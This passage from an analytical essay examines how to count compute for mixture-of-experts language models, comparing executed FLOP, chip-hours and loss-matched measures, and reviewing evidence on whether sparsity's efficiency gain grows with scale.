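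*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) uses a dense model only as a reference point. It takes the per-token compute of a dense model with the same total parameters and multiplies it by the fraction of that compute that the MoE model uses, so the resulting figure is still close to executed operations. Lu's term has no settled meaning. *MoEMB* (2026), a paper about models that turn images and text into vectors, reports "logical FLOP counts" but bases the figures for its experts on the operations that the chips physically execute.

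Lu argues that engineers already use something close to logical compute when they report model FLOPs utilisation, which is the rate at which a cluster does the arithmetic the model requires, divided by the chips' peak speed. This argument is somewhat persuasive for number formats, but for sparsity it depends on an old formula that overstates utilisation. Jiang and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes the model uses every parameter, so it overstates utilisation threefold if one expert in three runs. They propose a corrected version that counts only the active experts and the router. In the example, the overstatement is eightfold, so a cluster running at 40% of its peak speed would appear to run at 320%.

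The best case for total parameters is memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) works out how many experts a chip has to read when it processes $b$ tokens together. If a layer has $n$ experts and uses one in $s$ of them for each token, the expected number is

$$n\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{s}\right)^{b}\right)$$

When each token activates one expert in eight, a batch of eight tokens uses about two-thirds of the experts, and a batch of 32 uses nearly 99%. Training batches are much larger, so memory traffic depends on almost all of the model's parameters, while the amount of arithmetic depends on the active ones.

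Epoch AI's newsletter uses the same distinction to estimate the cost of serving GPT-4, which it assumes has 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of them active. On that assumption, GPT-4 needs as much arithmetic as a dense model with 275 billion parameters, but as much memory traffic as one with 1.8 trillion. For generating short texts quickly, where memory and communication between chips limit speed, the newsletter combines several such figures into a dense equivalent of about 950 billion parameters. For reading a long prompt, where arithmetic limits speed, the full saving from sparsity applies. These estimates concern serving, and training has its own bottlenecks, but they suggest that an MoE model has a different dense equivalent for each resource.

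### A scaling theory in active parameters

A theoretical result from 2026 supports using active parameters in the scaling law. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proves an upper bound on the expected squared error of an MoE Transformer after training on $n$ samples. Apart from slowly varying factors, it is

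$$\text{error} \lesssim N_a^{-2\beta/d} + \frac{N_a}{n} + \frac{L_T\,\ell\,k\log(eM/k)}{n}$$

The first term is the error from approximating the target function with a model that has $N_a$ active parameters. It depends on how smooth that function is ($\beta$) and on the number of dimensions in which the data really vary ($d$). The second is the error from estimating those parameters with limited data. The third comes from the number of ways $L_T$ layers can send $\ell$ tokens to $k$ of $M$ experts.

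Compute is proportional to $nN_a$. For a fixed compute budget $C$, and where routing is a small part of the error, the bound is lowest when

$$N_a \propto C^{\,d/(2\beta+2d)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto C^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$$

The exponents are the same as those the theory gives for dense networks. Lu also claims that sparsity leaves the exponent unchanged, but he derives this from a dense loss formula and assumes that sparsity doesn't affect its exponents. The total number of experts affects the bound only through the logarithm in the routing term. Going from 16 to 64 experts with four active raises that term by about 58%, so according to the bound, having more experts is slightly harmful.

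The paper's own experiments conflict with its worst-case bound. At fixed compute and with four active experts, increasing the total from 16 to 64 experts lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Loss did rise with the routing term when there were at most eight experts for each active one, but it fell again with much larger pools. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the improvement to experts specialising, which the bound can't capture. The experiments were tiny, with at most 800,000 training tokens in the runs that varied the amount of data, and the measured exponents matched the theory only in rough magnitude.

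An upper bound can't show that inactive parameters are useless, but it does show that the law can keep its dense form when $C$ counts executed operations. The law's extension to sparse models is therefore no reason to redefine compute. The result is also compatible with loss-matched compute, since multiplying every run's operations by 3 shifts the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope. Counting total parameters would also preserve the slope if every model had the same sparsity ratio. It doesn't when the ratio changes, because adding inactive experts barely changes the bound, and the measured benefit varies across experiments.

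### Counting chip-hours, energy or money

Operations leave out the time that chips spend waiting for data. An analyst can include it by measuring the training run in chip-hours. If the dense and MoE models train on the same chips, the gain becomes

$$G_{\text{chip-hours}} = G_{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{U_{\text{MoE}}}{U_{\text{dense}}}$$

where $U$ is the fraction of peak speed that each model achieves, counting active parameters only. If the dense model runs at 45% and the MoE model at 30%, a threefold gain in operations becomes a twofold gain in chip-hours. At 15% the gain disappears.

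The size of this correction depends on the design. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) note in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that two architectures of the same predicted quality can differ several-fold in training speed. The three Amazon researchers trained MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. With a budget of 3.3e21 operations, the best model under their law is always the sparsest one within the range of the data, in which 98.5% of the parameters are inactive, a sparsity ratio of about 67. But four machines with Nvidia's B200 chips can't complete that many operations on this model in five days, because models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive run too slowly.

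When the researchers optimised for the cluster instead, they got a less sparse model with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model could reach in the same five days. As a check, they trained models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The ranking by loss reversed when they plotted the models against hardware time (measured as the operations the chips could have done at peak speed) instead of the operations the models needed. So the choice of unit can change which of two designs looks more efficient, as well as the size of the gain.

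Energy also depends on the power the chips draw, and money on their price, so both measures mix the algorithm with the hardware. Chip-hours depend on the hardware too, so Lu had to convert DeepSeek's 2.78 million hours on H800 chips into 2.22 million hours on the faster H100 before comparing them with Meta's. Lu intends this mixture, since $E_{\text{logical}}$ is supposed to cover the whole system, but it is a drawback for a forecaster who wants to project software separately from chips. Abnar and colleagues defend FLOP on similar grounds, arguing that ignoring hardware differences is reasonable when comparing similar models under fixed conditions. To account for memory, they also looked for the best sparsity with total parameters held fixed.

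Measuring compute in chip-hours doesn't move the gain from sparsity into the compute term. A developer who needs 2e6 chip-hours instead of 4e6 to reach the same loss has still found a better method, and the multiplier still compares the sparse model with a dense one. The measured gain is usually smaller in chip-hours, because MoE models spend more time moving data.

### The costs of a loss-matched compute figure

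Loss-matched compute is harder to check than executed operations, and at the largest scales somebody would also have to extrapolate the dense curve from smaller models. It differs, too, from what policy researchers have generally meant by "compute". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations executed over the whole training process.

The result also depends on the text used to measure loss. Based on Microsoft AI's results for 1,024 experts, for example, the same run's matched compute would be about 25% larger if loss were measured on general knowledge rather than multilingual text. A multiplier varies just as much, but readers expect a multiplier, and not a count of operations, to depend on the benchmark.

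The figure can also change after training has ended. If researchers find a way to train dense models to the same loss with 1.5 times less compute, the dense equivalent of the example run falls from 3e25 to 2e25 FLOP, although nothing about the run has changed. This is the unstable baseline that Lu wanted to avoid. He could fix it by keeping one dense recipe permanently, but the recipe would become outdated. After a few years the architecture factor would also include better data, better optimisers and all other improvements made since, and analysts would have to extrapolate the old recipe to scales at which nobody had ever used it. The total-parameter formula avoids these problems because anyone can calculate it from two published numbers, but it is the version that predicts the wrong loss.

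## The view that no single multiplier exists, because the gain depends on scale and baseline

Analysts who treat sparsity as an algorithm and those who treat it as compute both accept the example model's multiplier of 3 and disagree only about where to enter it. Some researchers doubt that a multiplier has a fixed value. If a design saves more on large training runs than on small ones, its gain comes partly from the design and partly from the size of the run, so the algorithm's share depends on the scale at which the analyst measures it.

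### Compute-dependent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models could keep improving if developers could not get more compute. They sorted past improvements into compute-independent advances, which save about the same proportion of compute on small and large runs, and compute-dependent advances, which help on large runs but have little benefit or even do harm on small ones. They estimated a compute multiplier for each advance from executed operations, which they took as active parameters times training steps.

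Sanderson and colleagues class mixture-of-experts (MoE) as compute-dependent and put its multiplier at 7 to 11. The lower figure comes from the Switch Transformer, an early MoE language model that trained about 7 times faster than a dense model with the same operations per token. The upper figure is the ratio of the chip-hours used to train a version of Llama 3 (30.84 million) to those used to train DeepSeek-V3, which performed at least as well. Comparing the two models' active parameters and token counts also gives a ratio of about 11, but the comparison includes the effects of other differences, such as DeepSeek-V3's more efficient form of attention and different training data. Sanderson and colleagues mention such confounders and consider 7 the more reliable figure.

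Neither comparison shows that the gain grows with compute, because each measures it at only one scale. The case for compute-dependence rests on other observations. At small scale, routing adds overhead and experts have less capacity to specialise. An MoE model also needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, which mostly exist in large clusters. But this hardware requirement affects who can afford to train the model, and it doesn't imply that the multiplier in FLOP rises as runs get longer.

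The team's own experiments left MoE out, because their models were too small for it. They trained two sizes of nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of OpenAI's GPT-2, for 50,000 steps with and without each of several other changes. Two of these alter attention to save work or memory, and the rest are general improvements to a Transformer:

| Change | Class | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
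|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The two attention methods improved with scale, as the classification predicts. They may have improved more than the table shows, because at the larger size both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1. But the changes classed as compute-independent lost much of their advantage between the two sizes. One multiplier fell from 1.87 to 1.35 when the model roughly doubled in size, so the two classes look more like tendencies than a clean division. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that compute-dependent advances tend to act on attention, but this doesn't explain MoE, whose layers replace the feed-forward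 network.

### The multiplier as a function

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures gains at many scales to see whether they change. It replaces the single compute-equivalent gain (CEG) with a CEG function $f(C)$, which gives the gain at each level of compute. In the calculations below, $C$ is the compute of the run that uses the newer method, so the older reference method needs $C \times f(C)$ to reach the same loss. An ordinary multiplier is the value of this function at one point, so it is incomplete without its $C$ unless the function is flat. The function is undefined where the older method's loss levels off above the newer method's.

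Their main experiment compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was a leading design for language models before the Transformer. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11.2 million. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each design. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, enough to pass the compute-optimal point. They then subtracted 1.9, an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results above 1e16 FLOP.

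The Transformer's loss above the floor fell as $C^{-0.093}$ and the LSTM's as $C^{-0.067}$. The lines are not parallel, and the exponents give the shape of $f$. An LSTM with compute $C f(C)$ has to match a Transformer with compute $C$, so $(C f(C))^{-0.067}$ has to be proportional to $C^{-0.093}$, and

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 210. At a loss of 5.3, which both designs reach with very little compute, the fitted curves give an advantage of 7.9 times. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave advantages of 6.28 times at that loss and 26 times at a loss of 4.4.

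Most of the other changes they tested had little effect on the slope. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer by undoing four improvements made after 2017, and its loss fell at nearly the same rate as the modern one's. Swapping the optimiser also made little difference. The gain from the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text does vary with scale. The researchers compared the rule mathematically with Kaplan and colleagues' earlier recommendation and found that the gap between the two narrows as compute rises, then widens, staying below tenfold for most budgets between 1e16 and 1e24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues' figures for the rule already showed a larger gain at PaLM's scale than at GPT-2's.

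### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for the decade to 2023, but could not find all of it at small scale. Their experiments on specific innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and published estimates for MoE, better data and better tokenization added less than another factor of 10. In the 2025 version of the paper, the combined gain was about 60-fold.

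The total gain rises sharply when the researchers extrapolate the Transformer's advantage to 1.3e22 FLOP, the budget they take for leading models in 2023. The 2025 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the gain at 6,930 times, the product of 725 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and about 2.6 for everything else. At 1e18 FLOP, it put the gain from the same innovations at only about 20 times, less than a decade of improvement in chips. The revised version lowers the larger estimate to 3,360 times, though the International Conference on Machine Learning's abstract still has the 2025 number. On a logarithmic scale, the revised figure covers about four-fifths of Ho and colleagues' total and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. For the smaller gap in the first version, the researchers suggested data selection, better tokenisation and a long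 tail of minor innovations as possible explanations.

If the gain depends on scale, then much of what Ho and colleagues measured as progress over time was growth in compute. Compute budgets for leading models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so such a gain would rise over time even without new inventions. A formula that includes the date can't separate growth in compute from invention. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes.

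The reconstructed total is very uncertain. One of the researchers' sensitivity checks gives a range from 485 to 35,860, and another gives 17 to 2.16 million. Both ranges include 22,000, but the second is also consistent with almost any account of the decade. The ranges are wide because the researchers extrapolate so far. At six operations per parameter per token, training the largest Transformer in the experiment took roughly 2e17 FLOP, about 65,000 times less than the 2023 budget. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 210 if the LSTM's exponent is 0.067, but by about 520 if it is 0.064 and 90 if it is 0.070.

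The LSTM curve is less certain than the Transformer curve. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. Given their exponent and floor, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, so another overlooked setting could change the comparison substantially. The Transformer's exponent is better supported, since another team using the same tokeniser and similar data found 0.092 to 0.106, although the original Chinchilla study, with a different tokeniser and different data, found 0.154.

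The experiments are good evidence that one major architecture's advantage over its predecessor grew with compute, because the gap widened within the range the researchers measured, but they are weak evidence about the size of that advantage at the frontier. They also provide no direct evidence about sparsity, because Gundlach and colleagues did not train any MoE models. The researchers assumed a gain of at most 2x, based on published comparisons, but other experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

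### One series of models, two growth rates

With that assumed factor of 2, the rate of algorithmic progress in the paper's example depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a developer trains a modern MoE Transformer every year, with the same design but more compute each time. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year if the reference algorithm is an LSTM, but stays at 2 if it is a dense Transformer.

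Both measurements are correct. The example includes no new ideas, so the 63% comes entirely from the widening gap between Transformers and LSTMs as compute grows. The 0% depends on the MoE gain over dense models being the same at every scale, and it would be positive if that gain rose with compute. Neither number measures how fast the field produces new ideas.

If multipliers were constants, changing the baseline would rescale every estimate by the same factor and leave growth rates unchanged. When gains depend on scale, the conversion factor depends on compute. An MoE model trained with compute $C$ matches a dense Transformer trained with $2C$, and an LSTM needs $2C \times f(2C)$ to match that, where $f$ is the dense Transformer's gain over the LSTM. Since $f$ grows as $C^{0.39}$, switching from a dense Transformer to MoE raises the multiplier against LSTMs by a factor of $2 \times 2^{0.39}$,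 or about 2.6, but the multiplier against dense Transformers by a factor of exactly 2. An analyst therefore can't find sparsity's contribution to a total measured from an LSTM by looking up how much compute it saves compared with a dense model.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that even if a forecaster were certain that efficiency would keep growing exponentially relative to some old algorithm, this would not guarantee any improvement on current models.

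### Dividing a gain between compute and algorithms

Scale-dependence also makes it hard for analysts to agree on how to divide up the improvement from one particular model to another. Such agreement would make the choice of baseline matter less. Suppose a developer moves from a dense model trained with 1e22 FLOP to an MoE model trained with 1e25 FLOP, and the MoE gain over dense models is 2 at 1e22 FLOP and 6 at 1e25. The new model matches a dense model trained with 6e25 FLOP, so effective compute has grown 6,000-fold.

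The developer could have switched to MoE first, doubling effective compute to 2e22, and then scaled up, raising it to 6e25, a factor of 3,000. Or it could have scaled the dense model by a factor of 1,000 first and then switched, which would have multiplied effective compute by 6.

| Order of the two steps | Credit to algorithms | Credit to compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, then scale | 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
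| Scale, then switch | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Average of the two orders, in logarithms | 3.5 | 1,730 | 6,000 |

The models at the start and the end are the same in every row. In logarithmic terms, the algorithm's share of the improvement is 8% in the first row and 21% in the second, and nothing about the two models favours either figure. If the gain had been 2 at both budgets, both orders would have given a factor of 2 for the algorithm and 1,000 for compute. For sparsity, then, the problem exists only to the extent that the gain over dense models changes with compute.

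The last row uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Averaging in logarithms gives $\sqrt{2 \times 6} \approx 3.5$ for the algorithm and $\sqrt{3{,}000 \times 1{,}000} \approx 1{,}730$ for compute. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes how Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson (one of Gundlach's co-authors) applied the rule to 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, after fitting scaling laws with separate terms for each developer and period. They concluded that scale alone explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

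A Shapley average has the advantage of a fixed rule, and its shares always add up to the whole, but it settles the question by convention. The figure of 3.5 isn't the gain anyone would measure at 1e22 or 1e25 FLOP, so it would mislead a developer that wanted to know how much compute switching would save at either budget.

An analyst can avoid averaging by reporting the overlap separately: 2 for the algorithm at the old scale, 1,000 for compute with the old design, and 3 for the two in combination. This keeps all the information but gives forecasters a third factor to project. Another option is to credit an algorithm with its gain at the time developers adopted it. Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 estimates put the Transformer's gain at about 91 times at 2017 budgets and 725 times at 2023 budgets, so this rule credits the algorithm with 91 and compute with the remaining factor of 8. The rule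 is reasonable for one invention with a clear date, but it works less well for MoE, which developers have adopted at different times and with very different sparsity ratios.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how far the accounting can go wrong. Estimates that treat algorithmic progress as a residual usually assume that capability equals $A \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. The paper's extreme alternative is

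$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here better algorithms help only while $A$ is below compute $T$. With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further has no effect. If $A$ stays at 1,000 while compute doubles from 100 to 200, capability rises from 10,000 to 40,000. An analyst who divides capability by compute gets 100 before the doubling and 200 after, and reports that algorithms have become twice as efficient, although no algorithm has changed.

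Cunningham and colleagues argue that the LSTM experiments show "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. That is a strong word for results from models with at most 29 million parameters, but disproving the formula only requires showing that the gain varies with scale, and in these experiments it did.

They also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing, which made such algorithms worth finding. A researcher with a small, fixed compute budget has little reason to look for a design that helps only on a huge cluster, and couldn't test it anyway. During a long compute shortage, researchers might instead get better at small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Scale-dependence would then partly reflect what developers were looking for, and might not continue if their circumstances changed. This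 matters for predictions about automated AI research, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses it in plausible arguments both for and against very rapid progress through software alone.

### What a stated baseline and scale can restore

An analyst can still measure the gain in a particular case. For example, another laboratory could check a multiplier of 3 measured at 1e25 FLOP against a compute-optimal dense Transformer trained on the same text. The accounting for the example model also still works, because both ways of entering the saving use the gain at that run's scale. Microsoft AI's ladder of model sizes already addresses most of the objection.

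The analyst cannot, however, apply the number elsewhere. If the MoE gain grew with compute at the rate in the attribution example, where it tripled over a thousandfold increase, a multiplier of 3 at 1e25 would become about 6 at 1e27. Using 3 for the larger run would understate its effective compute by about half. At 1e23, the gain would be only about 1.4, so a developer of small models who relied on 3 would expect about twice the actual gain.

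Gains from separate studies are also hard to combine, even when all of them were measured at the same scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with their Retro Transformer, which lacks four modern improvements. Multiplying the separate gains from those improvements predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7 times, and the experiment found 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component from a finished design can likewise make that component look more valuable than it was.

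This dependence affects any estimate that combines published multipliers, such as one that multiplies a gain of 3 from sparsity by the gains from a better optimiser and more efficient attention. Each multiplier was measured with the rest of the model held fixed, usually at a different size and against a different baseline. Measuring the combined gain requires training the old and new designs at the scale in question and comparing them directly. At 1e25 FLOP and above, this means spending a lot of money mainly to produce an out-of-date dense model.

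## How large the gain is and whether it grows with compute

Published comparisons of MoE and dense models stop far short of 1e25 FLOP. At the scales they cover, the measured efficiency gain ranges from none to a factor of more than 20. Early studies found that the gain shrank as compute increased, while later ones found that it grew. Much of the disagreement comes from how many tokens the researchers trained each model on.

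### Comparisons with a fixed number of tokens

In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) trained every model on 300 billion tokens. Their dense models had 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and their MoE models had 15 billion to 1.1 trillion in total. The MoE models had 512 experts in every second feed-forward layer, with two active per token. Each had the same width, depth and training settings as a dense model and took 20–30% more operations to train than that model.

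The researchers estimated the multiplier by interpolating between their models. On the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets that mostly differ from the training text, the multiplier fell as compute rose. The MoE models needed about a quarter of the compute to match dense models trained with 2e21 to 6e21 FLOP (a multiplier of 4), but about half to match dense models trained with 3e22 FLOP (a multiplier of 2). On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, the multiplier was between 8 and 16.

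*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, the 2022 study by Clark and colleagues that introduced the effective parameter count, found that the advantage could disappear altogether. Its law has the form

$$L \propto N^{-a}\,E^{-(b + c\log N)}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model and $E$ is how many times larger the MoE layers are than ordinary feed-forward layers. The benefit of adding experts depends on the exponent $b + c\log N$. The researchers found that the benefit shrank as models grew, which means that $c$ is negative and that above some size extra experts stop helping. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier MoE scaling laws, and this is the only one that leaves out the amount of training text.

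With a fixed token count, larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. In the experiments by Artetxe and colleagues, the smallest MoE model had roughly 1,800 tokens per active parameter and the largest had about 34. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 for a dense model, but an MoE model needs more, so 34 may not be enough.

### Why MoE models need more tokens

Suppose that an MoE model with $N_a$ active parameters always performs like a dense model with $k$ times as many. If $f(N, D)$ is the loss of a dense model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens, then

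$$L_{\text{MoE}}(N_a, D) = f(kN_a, D)$$

The MoE run takes $6N_aD$ operations, and the dense run with the same loss takes $6kN_aD$, so the compute multiplier is $k$. Both models train on the same text, so the MoE model has $k$ times as many tokens per active parameter. If 20 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal for dense models, an MoE model with a gain of 4 needs about 80 per active parameter.

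Measurements by Tian and colleagues agree with this simple model. They fitted one set of formulas for the best division of compute between model size and tokens, and another for the multiplier itself. At 1e20 FLOP, for the layout on which they tuned their training settings, the first set gives the MoE model 2.4 times as many tokens relative to its size as the dense model, and the second gives a multiplier of 2.5. At 1e22 FLOP the figures are 3.2 and 3.6. (They count only the forward pass, so these budgets are about three times larger under the rule $6N_aD$.)

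By this standard, the largest MoE model in the 2021 study had less than half the tokens it would have needed for a gain of 4. But the simple model doesn't explain why the gain shrank, because with a constant $k$ the gain is the same at any token count. Extra experts must also help less when each has been trained on little text. Tian and colleagues found some evidence of this in training curves, where a dense model's loss fell faster at first and the MoE model caught up later. They conclude that Clark and colleagues' MoE models were undertrained relative to the dense ones.

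Other differences could have contributed. The 2021 MoE models used hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) chosen for dense models, and Artetxe and colleagues tested only one MoE design, which they acknowledge might not have suited large models.

### Experiments that vary the number of tokens

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied both the number of tokens and the size of the experts. They define granularity, $G$, as how many times smaller an expert is than an ordinary feed-forward layer. A model with $G = 8$ sends each token to eight small experts instead of one large one, so the number of active parameters stays the same. They ran more than 100 experiments with 16 to 130 billion tokens and 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, always with MoE layers 64 times larger than their active part.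 Their fitted law is

$$L = c + \frac{a + g\,G^{-\gamma}}{N^{\alpha}} + b\,D^{-\beta}$$

Commentators often quote this paper for its claim of a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP, but it also predicts a gain of more than 40-fold above 1e25 FLOP. The 20-fold claim follows from the paper's scaling law, since the published coefficients give a multiplier of about 24 at 1e20 FLOP if $G$ is 16 and the compute used for routing is ignored. This calculation requires $N$ to mean total parameters, as the paper defines it. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* presents the same formula with $N$ as active parameters, but the coefficients would then make the MoE model worse than the dense one at 1e20 FLOP.

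The experiments don't test the claim directly. Only about one in 43 parameters is active in these designs, so the largest run took at most about 7e19 FLOP. According to the law, the best MoE model for 1e20 FLOP has about 27 billion total parameters, seven times as many as the largest model that Krajewski and colleagues trained. They also used the same hyperparameters throughout. Tian and colleagues, who retuned theirs for each budget, usually found gains below 10x. They attribute the difference to the hyperparameters, a different definition of granularity and the sparser design in the 2024 paper. For a model with one in 64 experts active, their formula gives a multiplier of about 5 at 1e20 FLOP.

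Abnar and colleagues searched for the best model at each of five budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. They varied the share of inactive experts from 0 to 98%, tuned the learning rate and other settings, and adjusted the number of tokens to the budget. At every budget, the sparser models had lower loss. The slope of loss against sparsity was about the same at every budget, and they saw no sign that the benefit diminished.

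They report differences in loss rather than compute multipliers. Commentators have read multipliers off their plots of about 3 for one active expert in eight and about 6 for one in 32. The fitted law in the paper supports both figures:

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{0.60}} + \frac{b}{D^{0.40}} + c\,(1-S)^{0.17} + \frac{d}{(1-S)^{0.16}N^{0.16}} + e$$

Here $N$ is total parameters and $S$ is the share of inactive experts. If one full-size expert is active per token, the published coefficients give compute multipliers of about 3 and 6 at 1e20 FLOP, and about 4 and 9 at 1e21. A roughly constant reduction in loss is equivalent to more compute at larger budgets, because a dense model needs more compute for each further reduction.

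In 2026, Sarkar and colleagues fitted a law of the same form to their own models, using a different definition of sparsity. They found that sparser models, which had more total and fewer active parameters, reached lower loss at all five budgets they tested.

The result depends on having no limit on total parameters, so the compute-optimal multiplier describes a developer who can keep adding memory. When Abnar and colleagues held total parameters fixed, more compute generally favoured denser models. Below about 500 million total parameters, a fully dense model was best at most budgets. A developer with a fixed amount of memory could therefore find that sparsity helps less as its training runs get longer.

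Tian and colleagues measured the multiplier itself at several scales. They trained over 300 models with forward-pass budgets from 1e18 to 3e20 FLOP. In their main experiment they kept the operations per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell steadily as the share of active experts fell, down to the lowest share tested, 0.8%. The multiplier rose with compute for every design. Their law for it is

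$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,a + d\log C + \beta\log G + \gamma(\log G)^2}, \qquad \hat{A} \approx A + 0.016$$

where $A$ is the share of experts that are active. Since $\hat{A}$ is below 1 and $d$ is negative, the multiplier rises with compute $C$. The published coefficients reproduce the paper's main prediction, a gain of just over 7 at 1e22 FLOP, if the logarithm of $C$ is base 10 and that of $G$ is base 2. The same design, with 3.1% of experts active and $G = 12$, has a gain of 2.9 at 1e18 and 4.5 at 1e20. The gain rises by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute.

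Sparsity has diminishing returns because of the added 0.016 in $\hat{A}$. Halving the active share from 25% to 12.5% almost halves $\hat{A}$, but halving it from 1% to 0.5% lowers $\hat{A}$ by only about a fifth. Microsoft AI's much larger models gained less from extra experts than the law predicts. The law predicts gains of about 1.3 for going from 256 experts to 512 and about 1.5 for going from 256 to 1,024, depending on the scale, but the measured gains were 1.19 and 1.35. One would expect a smaller gain in a network where only every second feed-forward layer is an MoE layer.

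The sweeps by Abnar et al. and Tian et al. are the best evidence that the gain doesn't shrink when each model gets the right number of tokens. But both stop at about 1e21 FLOP in total, and the gain in the 2021 study shrank between 2e21 and 3e22 FLOP, so the sweeps don't rule out a decline at larger budgets.

### The assumption of a twofold gain

The much smaller figure that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a gain of at most 2, rests on five earlier papers:

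- Riquelme and colleagues (2021), who studied image recognition, found slightly less than 2.
- He (2024), who tested models with very large numbers of small experts, found substantially less than 2 at equal compute.
- Li and colleagues (2025), whose paper on "strictly equal" resources came up earlier, found that MoE models came close to dense models with about twice the compute, as Gundlach and colleagues summarise it.
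- Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) reported larger gains for OLMoE, an open MoE model, but without a controlled comparison at equal compute.
- Tay and colleagues (2023) found similar scaling behaviour in noisy results.

This is weak evidence for an upper limit of 2. One of the five papers is about images, one has no controlled comparison, and another has noisy results. The list also omits the 2021 study that found a factor of 4 at moderate budgets. Gundlach and colleagues call the figure conservative and leave a proper scaling study to future work. They also say that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may give gains that depend on compute, but they exclude these because their reconstruction ends in 2023. The assumption is easier to defend for that period than for current models, which often have many more experts, each of them smaller.

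Critics of the twofold figure argue that it comes from unfair comparisons. An MoE model needs more training tokens per active parameter than a dense model, so training both at the same active size on the same text gives the MoE model too little data to reach its full advantage.

The simple model above gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a dense model is compute-optimal under the Chinchilla law, with the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues use (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens). An MoE model with the same active parameters is trained on the same number of tokens, and its loss is compared with that of larger compute-optimal dense models. A true multiplier of 3 would then be measured as 2.7, and a true multiplier of 6 as about 4.5.

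The critics are therefore right about the direction of the error, but in this calculation it is too small to reduce a gain of 6 to 2. Coarse experts, modest sparsity and untuned settings probably account for some of the remaining difference. The effect of the error could also be larger if both models were trained on too few tokens, since experts seem to help less in that case.

A twofold gain looks too low for recent designs. Between 1e20 and 1e21 FLOP, the two compute-tuned studies give multipliers of roughly 4 to 9 for models with about one in 32 experts active, and about 2.5 to 4 for models with one in eight active. The multiplier of 3 in the example with 100 billion active parameters is in line with these measurements, although the run in that example is about 10,000 times larger.

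### Ling-mini-beta under the same standard

In the largest recent test, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the researchers reported a more than sevenfold gain. That figure is the ratio of the two models' active parameters, which they had chosen in advance. The small gap in loss adds some uncertainty, since 0.01 would be worth about 10% of the compute under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent if the loss was about 2.

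Ling-mini-beta and the dense model were trained on the same number of tokens, but the comparison doesn't have the problem that the critics describe. Ling-mini-beta had about 1,170 tokens per active parameter and the dense model had 164, a ratio of about 7, which is what a sevenfold gain requires.

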